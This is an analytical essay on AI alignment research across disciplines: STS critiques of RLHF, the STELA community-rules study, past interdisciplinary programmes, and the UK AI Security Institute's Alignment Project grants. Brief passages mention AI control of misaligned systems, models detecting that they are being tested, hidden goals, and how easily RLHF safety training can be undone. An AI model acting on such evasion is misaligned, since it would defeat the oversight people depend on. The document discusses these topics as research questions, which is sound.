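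The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had difficulty with scalable oversight in an advice tool based on IBM's Watson, on which it spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe say it could not adapt to a 2018 drug that regulators approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They say the project shut down as a result, but the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017, so the drug did not end the project. It may still illustrate the tool's weakness. IBM's most successful Watson product in health care worked on genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded, so the choice of task seems to have mattered a good deal.

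Raji and Dobbe conclude that a technological malfunction is "hardly ever" the reported cause in such cases. This goes too far, because they chose only a handful of cases and the software failed in both crashes. Better software or more attentive people might have saved two lives. But the crashes show that a safety feature can work as designed and still fail to protect anyone. If nobody reads the logs, a company that records everything its AI agents do is in the same position as Uber.

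### Limits of RLHF

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues work in computing, linguistics, philosophy and engineering. They accept that RLHF has improved language models, but argue that it is "deeply insufficient" for making them safe or ethical.

They argue that raters judge answers out of context, while much of the harm arises in use. Raters also compare answers, so the one they choose may only be the less harmful of two bad ones. The aims can also conflict, since a chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless. A friendly chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is pleasant to use, but may mislead people about what kind of thing they are talking to.

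They also argue that there is no detailed set of values that everyone shares, and that values change. Preference data therefore record, at best, what some people thought at one time. Developers would have to decide which later changes in values justify retraining, which is another value judgement.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues take their most distinctive argument from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, described a "curse of flexibility": software has few of the physical limits that constrain machines, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see flattery partly as an example. Agreeing with the user is helpful in some situations and harmful in others, and they doubt that a general-purpose chatbot can reliably tell these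 situations apart.

Their argument about honesty is weaker. They say language models can't introspect, so a model's statement "I'm not sure" tells us nothing about its actual confidence. But the definition of honesty they quote requires calibration, meaning that when a model claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. A developer can check this by counting right and wrong answers, whether or not the model can introspect.

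Technical researchers accept much of the rest of this critique. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies the choice of whose values to encode as a fundamental problem and warns against relying on RLHF alone. Anthropic's researchers had already reported in 2022 that they were running into the limits of human feedback.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to add. *Open Problems* recommends several layers of safety measures and more openness about research. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want people to design the institutions and decision procedures around an AI system together with the technology. An earlier version of their paper, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), went further and urged the field to stop building large general-purpose models and build smaller ones with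 limited purposes instead.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote both that paper and the study of accidents, makes the fullest case for this change in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He is responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts that defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, operators, work instructions and surroundings, so a model on its own can be reliable but not safe.

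High reliability is not sufficient for safety, since an accurate face-recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. It isn't necessary either, because pilots can usually fly safely even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong. They get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

Reliability and safety can conflict. In a hypothetical example, a model gives the wrong drug dose in 1 answer out of 100, and pharmacists catch 95% of these errors, so one wrong dose in every 2,000 answers reaches a patient. A new model makes errors a fifth as often, in 1 answer out of 500, but the pharmacists come to trust it and catch only half of them. One wrong dose in every 1,000 answers now reaches a patient, which is twice the earlier rate.

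The ease of altering models also supports Dobbe's argument. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that people can undo RLHF safety training fairly easily, for example by training the model further. The safety of a model that anyone can download therefore depends partly on who downloads it.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can specify what safety requires without knowing where people will use a system. This is a good reason not to certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use. Work on the model can still be useful, just as bridge builders need to know how strong their steel is even though the steelmaker can't certify the bridge. Dobbe himself says that engineers should derive requirements for the model from the needs of the whole system. Someone then has to build a model that meets those requirements. He recommends simpler, purpose-built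 systems for many safety-critical settings, which is easier to accept for a hospital's dosing software than for a chatbot that people use for tasks as different as finding recipes and writing short stories.

### Asking communities for rules

Most of this work criticises what developers do, but Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to produce something developers could use. In *STELA*, they asked members of four historically marginalised groups in the United States how a chatbot should behave.

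Experts on hate speech first listed themes that mattered to women and to Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. The researchers used a language model to generate conversations on these themes, and picked examples that were neither clearly fine nor clearly offensive. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 people met online in eight focus groups, two for each of the four populations. Participants, who were paid $150 each, rated the examples beforehand, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again.

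In one example, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks whether he can get a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first says he is probably eligible. When he mentions his five years in industry, it tells him he is no longer considered underprivileged. A participant objected that such an answer could discourage someone from applying.

Two researchers separately turned participants' comments into rules, then merged their lists. For example, three groups had objected to a chatbot that guesses what users want, so the researchers wrote a rule against assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. Outside experts checked whether the wording was faithful to what participants had said. The final list has 38 rules.

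Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules into ten categories and compared them with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The figures here cover six of the categories. A rule can belong to more than one category, and each figure is one category's share of all the category labels in a set of rules.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
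| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Respecting rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The participants put more weight on a chatbot being impartial and admitting what it doesn't know. Most did not want it to confirm their beliefs or argue with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, however, people rated flattering answers higher. People may want something different from a chatbot when it is judging their own quarrel than when they are discussing how it should behave.

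The low figure for harmlessness is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately left out the most offensive examples, and none of the examples was meant to be about weapons or self-harm, which Llama 2's rules cover. Participants had little reason to propose rules on subjects they never discussed. The study also had no comparison group. If eight groups of other Americans had discussed the same examples, they might have asked for impartiality just as often, and the difference from the developers' rules would have little to do with marginalisation.

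Bergman and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they acknowledge that participants did not propose rules directly or have to reach a consensus. They leave open whether community rules reduce harm more than developers' rules do. They report no model trained on the 38 rules, and there seems to be no public sign that Google DeepMind or anyone else has since used the rules or repeated the study elsewhere.

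Curtis and colleagues report that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have run or funded public deliberations, and warn of "democracy washing", in which a company consults people without giving them any real power. An STS researcher could check for this by tracing a rule from the meeting where someone suggested it through to the training data, and finding out who changed or dropped it.

### Replies from alignment researchers

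Engineers could object that this kind of work rarely gives them anything to build. Iyad Rahwan made much the same point in his remark about the divide between humanities scholars and engineers. The objection is fair when applied to the broadest critiques. "Design the institutions as well" is reasonable advice for a government, but an engineer can't use it to work out how to change a reward model.

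STELA is a partial answer, because raters or an AI evaluator could apply its rules. Some would be difficult to apply, such as one that requires several perspectives on a political issue but also a clear note if the facts strongly favour one side. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) offer a method closer to ordinary engineering, which they tried in several organisational settings. A team examines a process that involves both people and software, identifies where unfairness could arise, and turns the findings into requirements.

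*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) describes calls from humanities scholars for "ethical refusal", which means asking whether a technology should exist at all. Sometimes the useful advice is not to build it. A regulator or a chief executive can act on that advice, but an engineer whose company has already decided to go ahead usually can't.

Another objection is that STS neglects the risks from future systems. Critics often make the opposite complaint about alignment research. Snoswell (2023), for example, argued in *What is 'AI alignment'?* that it tends to focus on hypothetical future AI and misses present harms such as exploitative labour. That description no longer fits much of the field, since all the leading labs use RLHF in products that people use every day, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*.

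The objection to STS is stronger. A fieldworker can't observe a system that doesn't exist, and neither interviews with raters nor focus groups on offensive speech would reveal the hidden goal that Jessica Hullman's reader imagined. STELA's rules, unlike Claude's, did not mention existential risk.

But the companies that would run such a system already exist, so researchers can find out now whether managers read the logs, whether a worried tester can delay a launch, and what happens to employees who report problems. Some alignment researchers want this work done. Curtis and colleagues, including Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, propose studying AI accidents in their social context and supporting whistleblowers, alongside research on the inner workings of models. Such studies would help with future systems only if people can still intervene when something goes wrong, so anyone who expects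 an AI system to outwit every overseer will see little point in them.

The last objection is that case studies do not generalise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a version of it when they excluded papers whose contribution applied to only one narrow area of use. The objection is correct about frequencies, because two car crashes can't show how often safety cultures fail.

A single case can still refute a general claim. The Tesla crash is a counterexample to the claim that a system is safe because a person can always interrupt it. A case can also reveal a mechanism to look for elsewhere, such as overreliance on machines, which has turned up in factories, cars and experiments with AI explanations.

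STS researchers could answer more of the objection by studying every model a company launched in a year, including the launches that went well. Raji and Dobbe mostly examined failures, so we can't tell from their work whether managers at safer companies also ignored their monitoring data.

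## What earlier interdisciplinary programmes show

An AI company could hire a psychologist to study fatigue among its raters and learn nothing from her if she arrives after the company has finalised the rating form, or spends her time on a survey that an engineer designed. Alignment research is too young to have a long record of such collaborations, but other fields have tried them for decades.

### Three ways for disciplines to meet

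For *Logics of interdisciplinarity*, Barry, Born and Weszkalnys (2008) spent eighteen months studying climate and environmental research, ethnography in the IT industry, and work that combines art and science. They questioned the common assumption that disciplines work together by merging, and described three modes of interdisciplinary work.

In the synthesis mode, fields combine their knowledge into something they share. For example, economists and climate scientists may build a single model of emissions, warming and growth.

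In the service mode, one field supplies data or advice to help answer questions that another field has set. For example, an artist has a service role if a laboratory hires her to make its results attractive to the public.

In the antagonistic mode, researchers work across disciplines because they think the existing ones have got something wrong. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, watched people struggle with a photocopier. She argued that its designers had misunderstood how people act by assuming that users follow a plan.

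Our psychologist could work in any of these modes. She could develop a theory of rating errors with the engineers, run the survey they ask for, or tell them that comparing pairs of answers is the wrong way to find out what people want. That criticism may be the most valuable to the company and is probably the hardest to say.

### Cooperation without agreement

Fields can cooperate without sharing a theory. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how people with different aims cooperated at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Trappers wanted money for animals, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's nature, and the museum's director wanted evidence about evolution. They all worked with the same specimens, and collectors filled in standard notes on where and when they had found each one. Star and Griesemer called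 things like these specimens and notes boundary objects, meaning that each group can use them for its own purposes while everyone still recognises them.

The historian Peter Galison found something similar in the language of physicists. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders often disagreed about what their terms meant, but they developed a simplified working language for the matters they had to settle together. He compared this language to the pidgins that form between trading peoples, and called the places where it develops "trading zones".

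Preference data could be a boundary object for alignment, since an engineer can use a rater's choice to train a reward model and a psychologist can use it as evidence of how people judge. But a shared object helps both fields only if both had a say in what it records. If the form records only which answer the rater chose, the engineer has all she needs, but the psychologist lacks the order of the answers, the time taken and the rater's reasons.

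### Cognitive science

The founders of cognitive science aimed to unite six disciplines in one science of the mind, which they thought could be built on the idea that cognition is computation. At the Macy conferences, which laid some of the groundwork in the 1940s and 1950s, communication among the participants was already "by no means easy", according to the host (quoted in Dale et al., 2024).

Cognitive science got its own journal in 1977, and universities set up degree programmes. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) examined the affiliations of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, its citation links with other journals, the fields in which cognitive science faculty had taken their doctorates, and what undergraduates in North American cognitive science programmes study. They concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field's research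 and that its degree programmes had strikingly little in common. In their view, the disciplines had worked side by side without becoming one coherent field.

Several cognitive scientists replied in another journal of the same society, most objecting more to the standard than to the data. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) wrote in their *Response* that the criteria did not fit the field, which was thriving in research and education. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* (2019) accepted that the field had not developed as its founders expected, but called it "alive and well". In *Becoming cognitive science*, Goldstone (2019) argued that the field has a coherent subject in what minds are, where they come from and how they work. Bender (2019) defended *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, and Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, thought it was too early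 to declare the field over.

Gentner's (2019) reply, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, is the most useful here because she concedes the most. She accepts that cognitive science has no single cohesive theory and shares the concern that psychology has too much weight, but she denies that the field has failed or that its founders wanted such a theory.

The defenders of cognitive science all work in the field, so their optimism is unsurprising, but they are right that a field can do well without a single theory. Psychology's dominance is a more serious problem than the lack of one for anyone who wants other disciplines' contributions to survive. The evidence for that dominance is also limited, because philosophers and neuroscientists may publish their work on the mind in other journals, and an author's department does not show whose ideas she uses.

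A discipline can come to dominate even if nobody tries to exclude the others. Suppose a journal receives equal numbers of papers with and without experiments, and accepts 30% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Experiments then make up 60% of what it publishes. If authors respond by submitting the same mix each year as the journal published the year before, the share rises to 69% in the second year and 88% in the fifth.

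These invented numbers illustrate an argument by the linguist Matthew Goldrick. He notes that reformers often want to bring more disciplines into cognitive science, but he thinks this treats only the symptoms. He thinks the underlying problem is a narrow idea of how researchers should come to understand the mind. In the example, editors could invite enough outsiders to make submissions equal again, but experiments would still fill 60% of the next volume and the drift would resume.

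Psychologists gained ground in cognitive science, but in alignment they would be among the newcomers, so neither their methods nor those of computer scientists seem to dominate in every field. The discipline that sets the standard of evidence probably has the advantage.

### Ethics and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was the international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, the STS scholar Ana Viseu (2015) describes the project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) as the first formal attempt to give the social sciences and humanities a part in governing science in this way. She dates the programme to 1988.

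ELSI funded research instead of placing scholars in laboratories. Its money came from the genome project, reportedly 3% to 5% of the project's budget, but it had its own administration and awarded its own grants.

Critics said the programme lacked independence, power and a clear mandate. Viseu agrees that it could not question the project that set it up and that it focused on the effects of decisions scientists had already made. Still, she credits it with funding important critical scholarship, including historical work on genetics, and doubts the same can be said of the later nanotechnology programme.

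She bases her verdict on a few examples, not an evaluation of the whole programme. A list of good books shows that grant holders could publish criticism, but not that any geneticist changed an experiment because of it.

### A social scientist in a nanotechnology laboratory

In 2003, the US Congress required the national nanotechnology programme to integrate research on social and ethical concerns with technical research "insofar as possible". In *Questioning interdisciplinarity*, Doubleday and Viseu write that policymakers saw no problem with such collaboration, although there was little research on how it worked in practice.

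From 2004 to 2007, Viseu was the in-house social scientist at a Cornell University facility where outside users come to build tiny devices. The facility had about 30 full-time staff and more than $100 million worth of equipment. She hoped to study how the laboratory worked and to develop new practices with its scientists, but at her first staff meeting they introduced her as the "ethics coordinator".

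She spent three nights in the cleanroom learning to make devices so that she could understand the work. Her colleagues warmed to her, but the director wanted to list her visit in the annual report as outreach, as if she were a member of the public. When she and a colleague sent 81 student interns two readings on the social side of laboratory work, the director objected that this was like teaching the language of mathematics instead of teaching that 2 plus 2 equals 4.

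On another occasion, the staff were planning videos to help users operate the machines safely. Viseu suggested asking users what they found difficult. The manager was willing to consult only "accommodating" users, which left out the people most likely to need the videos.

Her explanation of why nobody can list the social issues of nanotechnology in advance stayed on the network's website for years. But her main product in the yearly reports was a database of references, which she had opposed because other groups were already building better ones. The managers were apparently satisfied, since they asked her to stay another six months when she resigned.

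This is one person's account, and the director might tell it differently. Viseu says many others in similar posts, mainly women, told her similar stories. People with bad experiences were more likely to approach her, so we can't tell from this how common such experiences are.

A second case makes it less likely that one difficult director caused the trouble. According to Viseu, Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett joined a US research centre for synthetic biology, hoping to work with its biologists as equals. They were the only participants who relied entirely on the centre for funding, and the experiment ended with Rabinow's dismissal. They later said they would have preferred open disagreement to the indifference they met, because disagreement advances knowledge. Viseu replies that it does so only between equals; when her own director disagreed with her, she worried about her position.

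### Funding, publications and citations

Case histories can't show whether working across fields usually puts researchers at a disadvantage. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the main Australian grant scheme for basic research between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose their project's fields from a list of 1,238 and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers adapted a measure of biodiversity to turn these choices into a score, *d*, which is 0 for a project in a single field and 1 for a project split evenly between fields that are as distant as possible.

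Their fitted curve for the chance of success is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

At *d* = 0 the chance of a grant is 20.5%, and at *d* = 1 it is 14.7%, or about six fewer grants for every hundred proposals. These are the extremes of *d*, so the gap between most pairs of proposals is smaller.

The pattern held in nearly all fields and remained when Bromham and colleagues accounted for the applicants' institutions and the number of investigators. This is a correlation, however, and they do not establish its cause. Reviewers may have trouble judging work outside their field, as Bammer suggests in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* Interdisciplinary proposals may also be less focused, or weaker on average. A funder could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same proposals to an ordinary panel and to one with experience of interdisciplinary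 projects.

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) examined what happens to people who do get to do the work. The draft of *Prominent but Less Productive* covers 854 scientists at 52 US research centres with ties to industry, and their roughly 32,000 articles. It scores each article by the fields of the works it cites:

score = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references in field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. Suppose half of an article's references are in psychology and half in machine learning, and the two fields have a similarity of 0.1. The score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.45. If the similarity were 0.8, the score would be 0.10.

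| | Less interdisciplinary scientist (20th percentile) | More interdisciplinary scientist (80th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | 26 | 24 |
| Citations | 253 | 297 |

Leahey and colleagues found that scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary published slightly less but received more citations. When they accounted for the citations lost by publishing fewer articles, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary work was also riskier, producing more articles with many citations and more with hardly any.

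Leahey and colleagues also compared scientists with themselves over time, and found that people published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary. So the drop can't be explained only by less productive people choosing such work. But interdisciplinary work may not be the cause. For example, starting a new project might both slow a scientist down and widen her reading. Leahey and colleagues describe their evidence on causes as associations.

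The researchers think the delay comes mostly from planning and doing the research, not from peer review. Scientists who wrote separate articles for different fields published more, so the difficulty seems to be combining distant fields within one article. The productivity penalty also shrank when the same people worked together repeatedly, and it almost disappeared in fields where interdisciplinary work is normal.

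The evidence that peer review does not harm interdisciplinary work is weaker. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review, but all 711 had been accepted. In a second test, preprints that were later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that were not. The draft reports collecting 220 preprints, but the two groups add up to 237. Leahey's later slides, *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, describe interviews with 18 scholars who had trained in a second field. The scholars reported trouble with evaluation as well as with doing the work.

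More recently, Unger, Erhard and colleagues studied early-career US physicists and psychologists in *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance*. They chose this group because its members don't yet have a secure place in academia and have been studied less. In the older sample, the results also held for the youngest fifth of the scientists, but that group included people up to 13 years past their doctorate. An average over only those scientists who published enough to stay in research doesn't show how many left.

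### How contributions get lost

Berube (2018) writes that scientists add social scientists to large grants, sometimes as "window dressing" and sometimes to assess the work. This service role can be useful, as when engineers need to know how quickly raters tire and a psychologist measures it. But the project loses something when her most valuable advice would be to change the question and she has no power to change it, as with Viseu's database.

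Viseu recommends hiring teams instead of one or two individuals, letting them decide what to work on, paying them from a source the host doesn't control, and having their peers judge the results. She also suggests returning to something like ELSI's separate grants, but with more autonomy. The drawback of separate grants is that scholars are further from the research, as ELSI's were, although they could criticise genetics. Viseu worked inside a laboratory, but she waited years before she felt safe to publish.

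The laboratory's director asked Viseu at her job interview whether it was too early to study the social implications of nanotechnology. A host that waits for the implications to appear will bring in social scientists after the main decisions have been made. Starting early doesn't guarantee influence over those decisions, either. ELSI began with the genome project, but its task was to study the consequences of a plan others had already made. For the company with the tired raters, when the psychologist starts probably matters less than whether the rating form can still be changed.

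Host institutions can adopt the language of STS without its methods. Viseu reports that Suchman, drawing on her years at Xerox, warned that the more successful a joint project is, the less room it leaves for differences and the more likely its hosts are to take over STS knowledge as their own. At Cornell, "social and ethical issues" remained as the title of a web portal, while the fieldwork meant to discover those issues met with suspicion. The director joked that staff should be careful what they said while Viseu was taking notes.

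This kind of loss has the least evidence of the four, because none of these studies traced a term from one field to another and checked what else the second field adopted with it. The reward model in alignment may be an example. Its developers adopted an equation from the psychology of choice, but not the practice of testing when people's choices violate it.

**Career penalties.** A researcher who expects to win fewer grants and publish more slowly may turn down an invitation to collaborate, or accept it and contribute only what her own discipline will reward. These penalties might help explain why teams with social scientists wrote a shrinking share of the AI papers that Markus and colleagues counted, though their data can't show this. The average penalty of two articles is small for a professor with a permanent post but could matter much more to someone like Viseu, who came to Cornell as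 she was finishing her doctorate. She left three years later for a tenure-track job in Canada, and the laboratory lost the only person who had learned both its techniques and how to study it.

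## How alignment projects have combined disciplines

People working on alignment have tried hiring social scientists, giving them grants, and bringing them together with engineers for a day or two. Most of these attempts are recent, so we know more about how they are organized than about what they have achieved.

### OpenAI's 2019 plan to hire social scientists

When OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019, it also advertised full-time jobs for people to run the experiments the paper proposed. It wanted applicants from fields such as social psychology, economics, political science, neuroscience and law who knew how to design rigorous experiments.

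ML researchers had already set the question, and OpenAI would pay the new staff to test whether methods such as debate work with real people. This was close to a service role, although it left them a lot of freedom in designing the experiments.

Social scientists had more control over the meetings that accompanied the plan. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the political scientist Margaret Levi and their colleague Federica Carugati led a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. OpenAI researchers helped organise it, and the group continued to meet regularly. OpenAI thanked them for their insights but did not say what had changed as a result.

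At least some of the research went ahead. By 2020, OpenAI's debates between people had exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and in 2025 theorists responded with prover-estimator debate. This is probably the best evidence from any of these projects that experiments with people changed technical alignment work, although the response took five years. The evidence does not show how many social scientists OpenAI hired or whether they could have changed the research question.

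Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2019 paper with Amanda Askell, is now chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the UK government. AISI also bases many of its questions for cognitive scientists on that paper, so its interest in the subject is not independent of the paper.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

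UK AISI set the research questions in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. The agenda lists eleven research areas, including cognitive science but not science and technology studies (STS). Another area, economic theory and game theory, also deals with people, though mostly through formal models. The other nine include cryptography, learning theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

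AISI divided the agenda into "discipline-specific questions" so that newcomers could go straight to the questions in their own field. On its page for applicants, The Alignment Project also invited proposals on problems outside the agenda, so a scholar of science and technology studies could apply, but she would first have to explain why her project belonged.

AISI's section for cognitive scientists already specifies the problem, which is how to train a model well when human judges are unreliable. AISI assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in theory know. This assumption suits computer programs, which either work or don't, better than feedback on a short story, where raters may disagree because they want different things. A psychologist could propose to study that disagreement instead, but reviewers would then have to decide whether her proposal was relevant.

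UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* put relevance first among its five criteria. The others were feasibility, innovation, clear outputs and the strength of the team. AISI encouraged collaboration between disciplines "where applicable" as one way of being innovative, but did not require it.

Applicants first described their problem in up to 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert whom AISI assigned. A panel that did not include the sponsors judged the proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

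According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The first stage therefore eliminated about seven in eight applicants, while roughly six in ten of those shortlisted got a grant. The published timetable allowed a week for the first stage, or more than 110 applications a day, though AISI may have taken longer. Reading that quickly probably favours proposals whose relevance is obvious, and a psychologist might need half of her 500-word application to explain why her method bears on alignment.

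The fund had grown to £27 million by the time AISI announced the grants in February 2026. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Divided evenly among 60 projects, the fund would provide £450,000 each.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects are selected and only allows the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. This is plausible because OpenAI joined late, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were there from the start, and the guidance allowed them to score applications. A fieldworker who wanted to study how Anthropic treats its raters would have good reason to ask whether the two companies did score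 applications.

UK AISI lists seven advisers who guide the fund's research focus. Four are professors of computer science or ML, and one runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The other two study people: Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, and Sydney Levine, the lead author of the paper on simulated agreements. In their statements of support, two of the computer scientists, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the project for seeking provable guarantees, which experiments on raters cannot provide.

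The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The delay probably hurts mixed teams more than others. The first round was open for six weeks, which is enough time for an ML group that already works together to write a proposal, but a psychologist and an engineer who met because of that round need another one to apply to.

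### Which disciplines won grants

UK AISI says the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement doesn't give the number of projects in each. Descriptions of eight projects give a rough idea of the mix. Three of the descriptions come from UK AISI, two from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, two from Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, and one from the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen. The table assigns each project to the field that supplies its main method or, if the description gives no method, to its leaders' field.

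| Project | Led from | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system designed to be safe, with one part checking another's hypotheses | LawZero | ML |
| Making the results of training easier to predict | Stanford | ML |
| Whether models notice that someone is testing them | ELLIS Institute | ML |
| What data an AI agent needs to reflect honest human preferences | Stanford | Statistics |
| Correcting misalignment by further training during use | Amii | Statistics |
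| Estimating how often very rare failures occur | Amii | Statistics |
| A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | Stanford | Mathematics |
| Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Yale and MIT | Economics |

None of the eight projects belongs to psychology, cognitive science or STS. But AISI chose three of them to show the range of the portfolio, and the other five come from AI institutes and an engineering department, which announce their own successes. Even a random sample of eight would miss every cognitive science project 41% of the time if the 60 included six of them, and 8% of the time if they included fifteen. The table is therefore compatible with a handful of cognitive science projects, and is weak evidence against a large number.

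The project on honest preferences is about people, although a professor of statistics and electrical engineering leads it. It would be counted near psychology by topic but not by method.

In its agenda, UK AISI asked whether safety measures would hold up if an AI system could do things that nobody had anticipated, and suggested using a theory from a 2005 paper by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. AISI then funded the two economists. They did not write the question, but they had the unusual advantage that it was already framed in terms of their own work, so they had little to translate between disciplines.

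They may also have produced one of the first results. According to Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh released a working paper in 2026 on governing an agent whose abilities and aims its overseer cannot fully observe. The subject matches their project, though the grant may not have paid for the paper. Research on people takes longer, so judging the Alignment Project by its first year of publications would probably underrate it.

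UK AISI has a separate, smaller programme for work on society. *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for protecting infrastructure and systems such as healthcare and financial markets from AI risks. STS scholars may find it easier to win funding there, but their findings would count as research on society, and alignment researchers might never read them.

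The research organisation CIFAR runs a Canadian AI safety programme that funds both theory and experiments with people. It funded the two Amii projects and supports a project in which the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and others, including staff of the AI safety group FAR.AI, will test how well AI can correct people's false beliefs in English and French. The subject of that project is misinformation, not alignment.

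The Alignment Project has no outcome data yet. Grant holders have to submit a final report, but even the one-year projects are unlikely to finish before 2027. AISI could learn more by also following the 41 teams it shortlisted but did not fund. If their work went equally well without the money, the grants made less difference than readers would conclude from the final reports.

### Cognitive scientists on AISI's own team

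AISI also employs cognitive scientists. Konstantinos Voudouris is on its alignment team, and Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is a research director at AISI.

In the plan UK AISI describes, researchers in fields such as complexity theory and game theory first try to prove that a training method will eventually produce a safe system. Others, including cognitive scientists, then test whether the theory applies in practice. For example, a proof about debate might assume that human judges get at most 10% of simple questions wrong. A psychologist can measure the error rate, and if it is 25%, the proof does not apply to real judges.

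The theorists set the question here too, but the psychologist's findings can force them to change their theory, as the obfuscated arguments did. She has much less influence if she only reports how satisfied the judges were. Whether one discipline's findings can prove the other wrong may therefore matter more than which one asked the question.

The cognitive scientists have influenced what AISI studies. They have a place in its agenda, and they helped write its argument that alignment is a human problem. There is no comparable public evidence that they have changed how any company trains its models. AISI is a government body and can only advise those companies.

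### A workshop for cognitive scientists

Voudouris and Summerfield also helped organise a workshop on alignment for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, with colleagues from Harvard, Edinburgh and New York University. The organisers planned for cognitive scientists to set the questions, such as how talking to AI systems changes people's values and what human feedback measures. They hoped the audience would help design further questions and methods.

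The schedule left little time for that. Six talks took up two and a half of the four hours, and small groups had 30 minutes to discuss which experiments would help most and which methods alignment researchers had neglected. The ten-minute closing session was to include information about AISI's funding. The Alignment Project was closed to applications by August, so anyone who wanted to apply would have had to wait for a different grant.

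Voudouris and colleagues note that the workshop plan is in the society's proceedings, but it can't show whether the workshop led to joint research. The organisers could find out by asking participants a year later whether they had started a project, and with whom. The speakers were mostly academics who already combined cognitive science with computing. A meeting like this can recruit psychologists to alignment, but it gives engineers at AI companies no particular reason to attend.

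### A workshop with equal numbers

In September 2025, 70 people from 43 institutions met for two days to discuss how people and AI systems can work together. About half came from machine learning and half from the social sciences. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports their conclusions.

The organisers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, took care to treat the disciplines equally. They chose the topics using a survey that everyone completed beforehand. Two experts with complementary backgrounds led each topic, and six mixed groups rotated between the topics.

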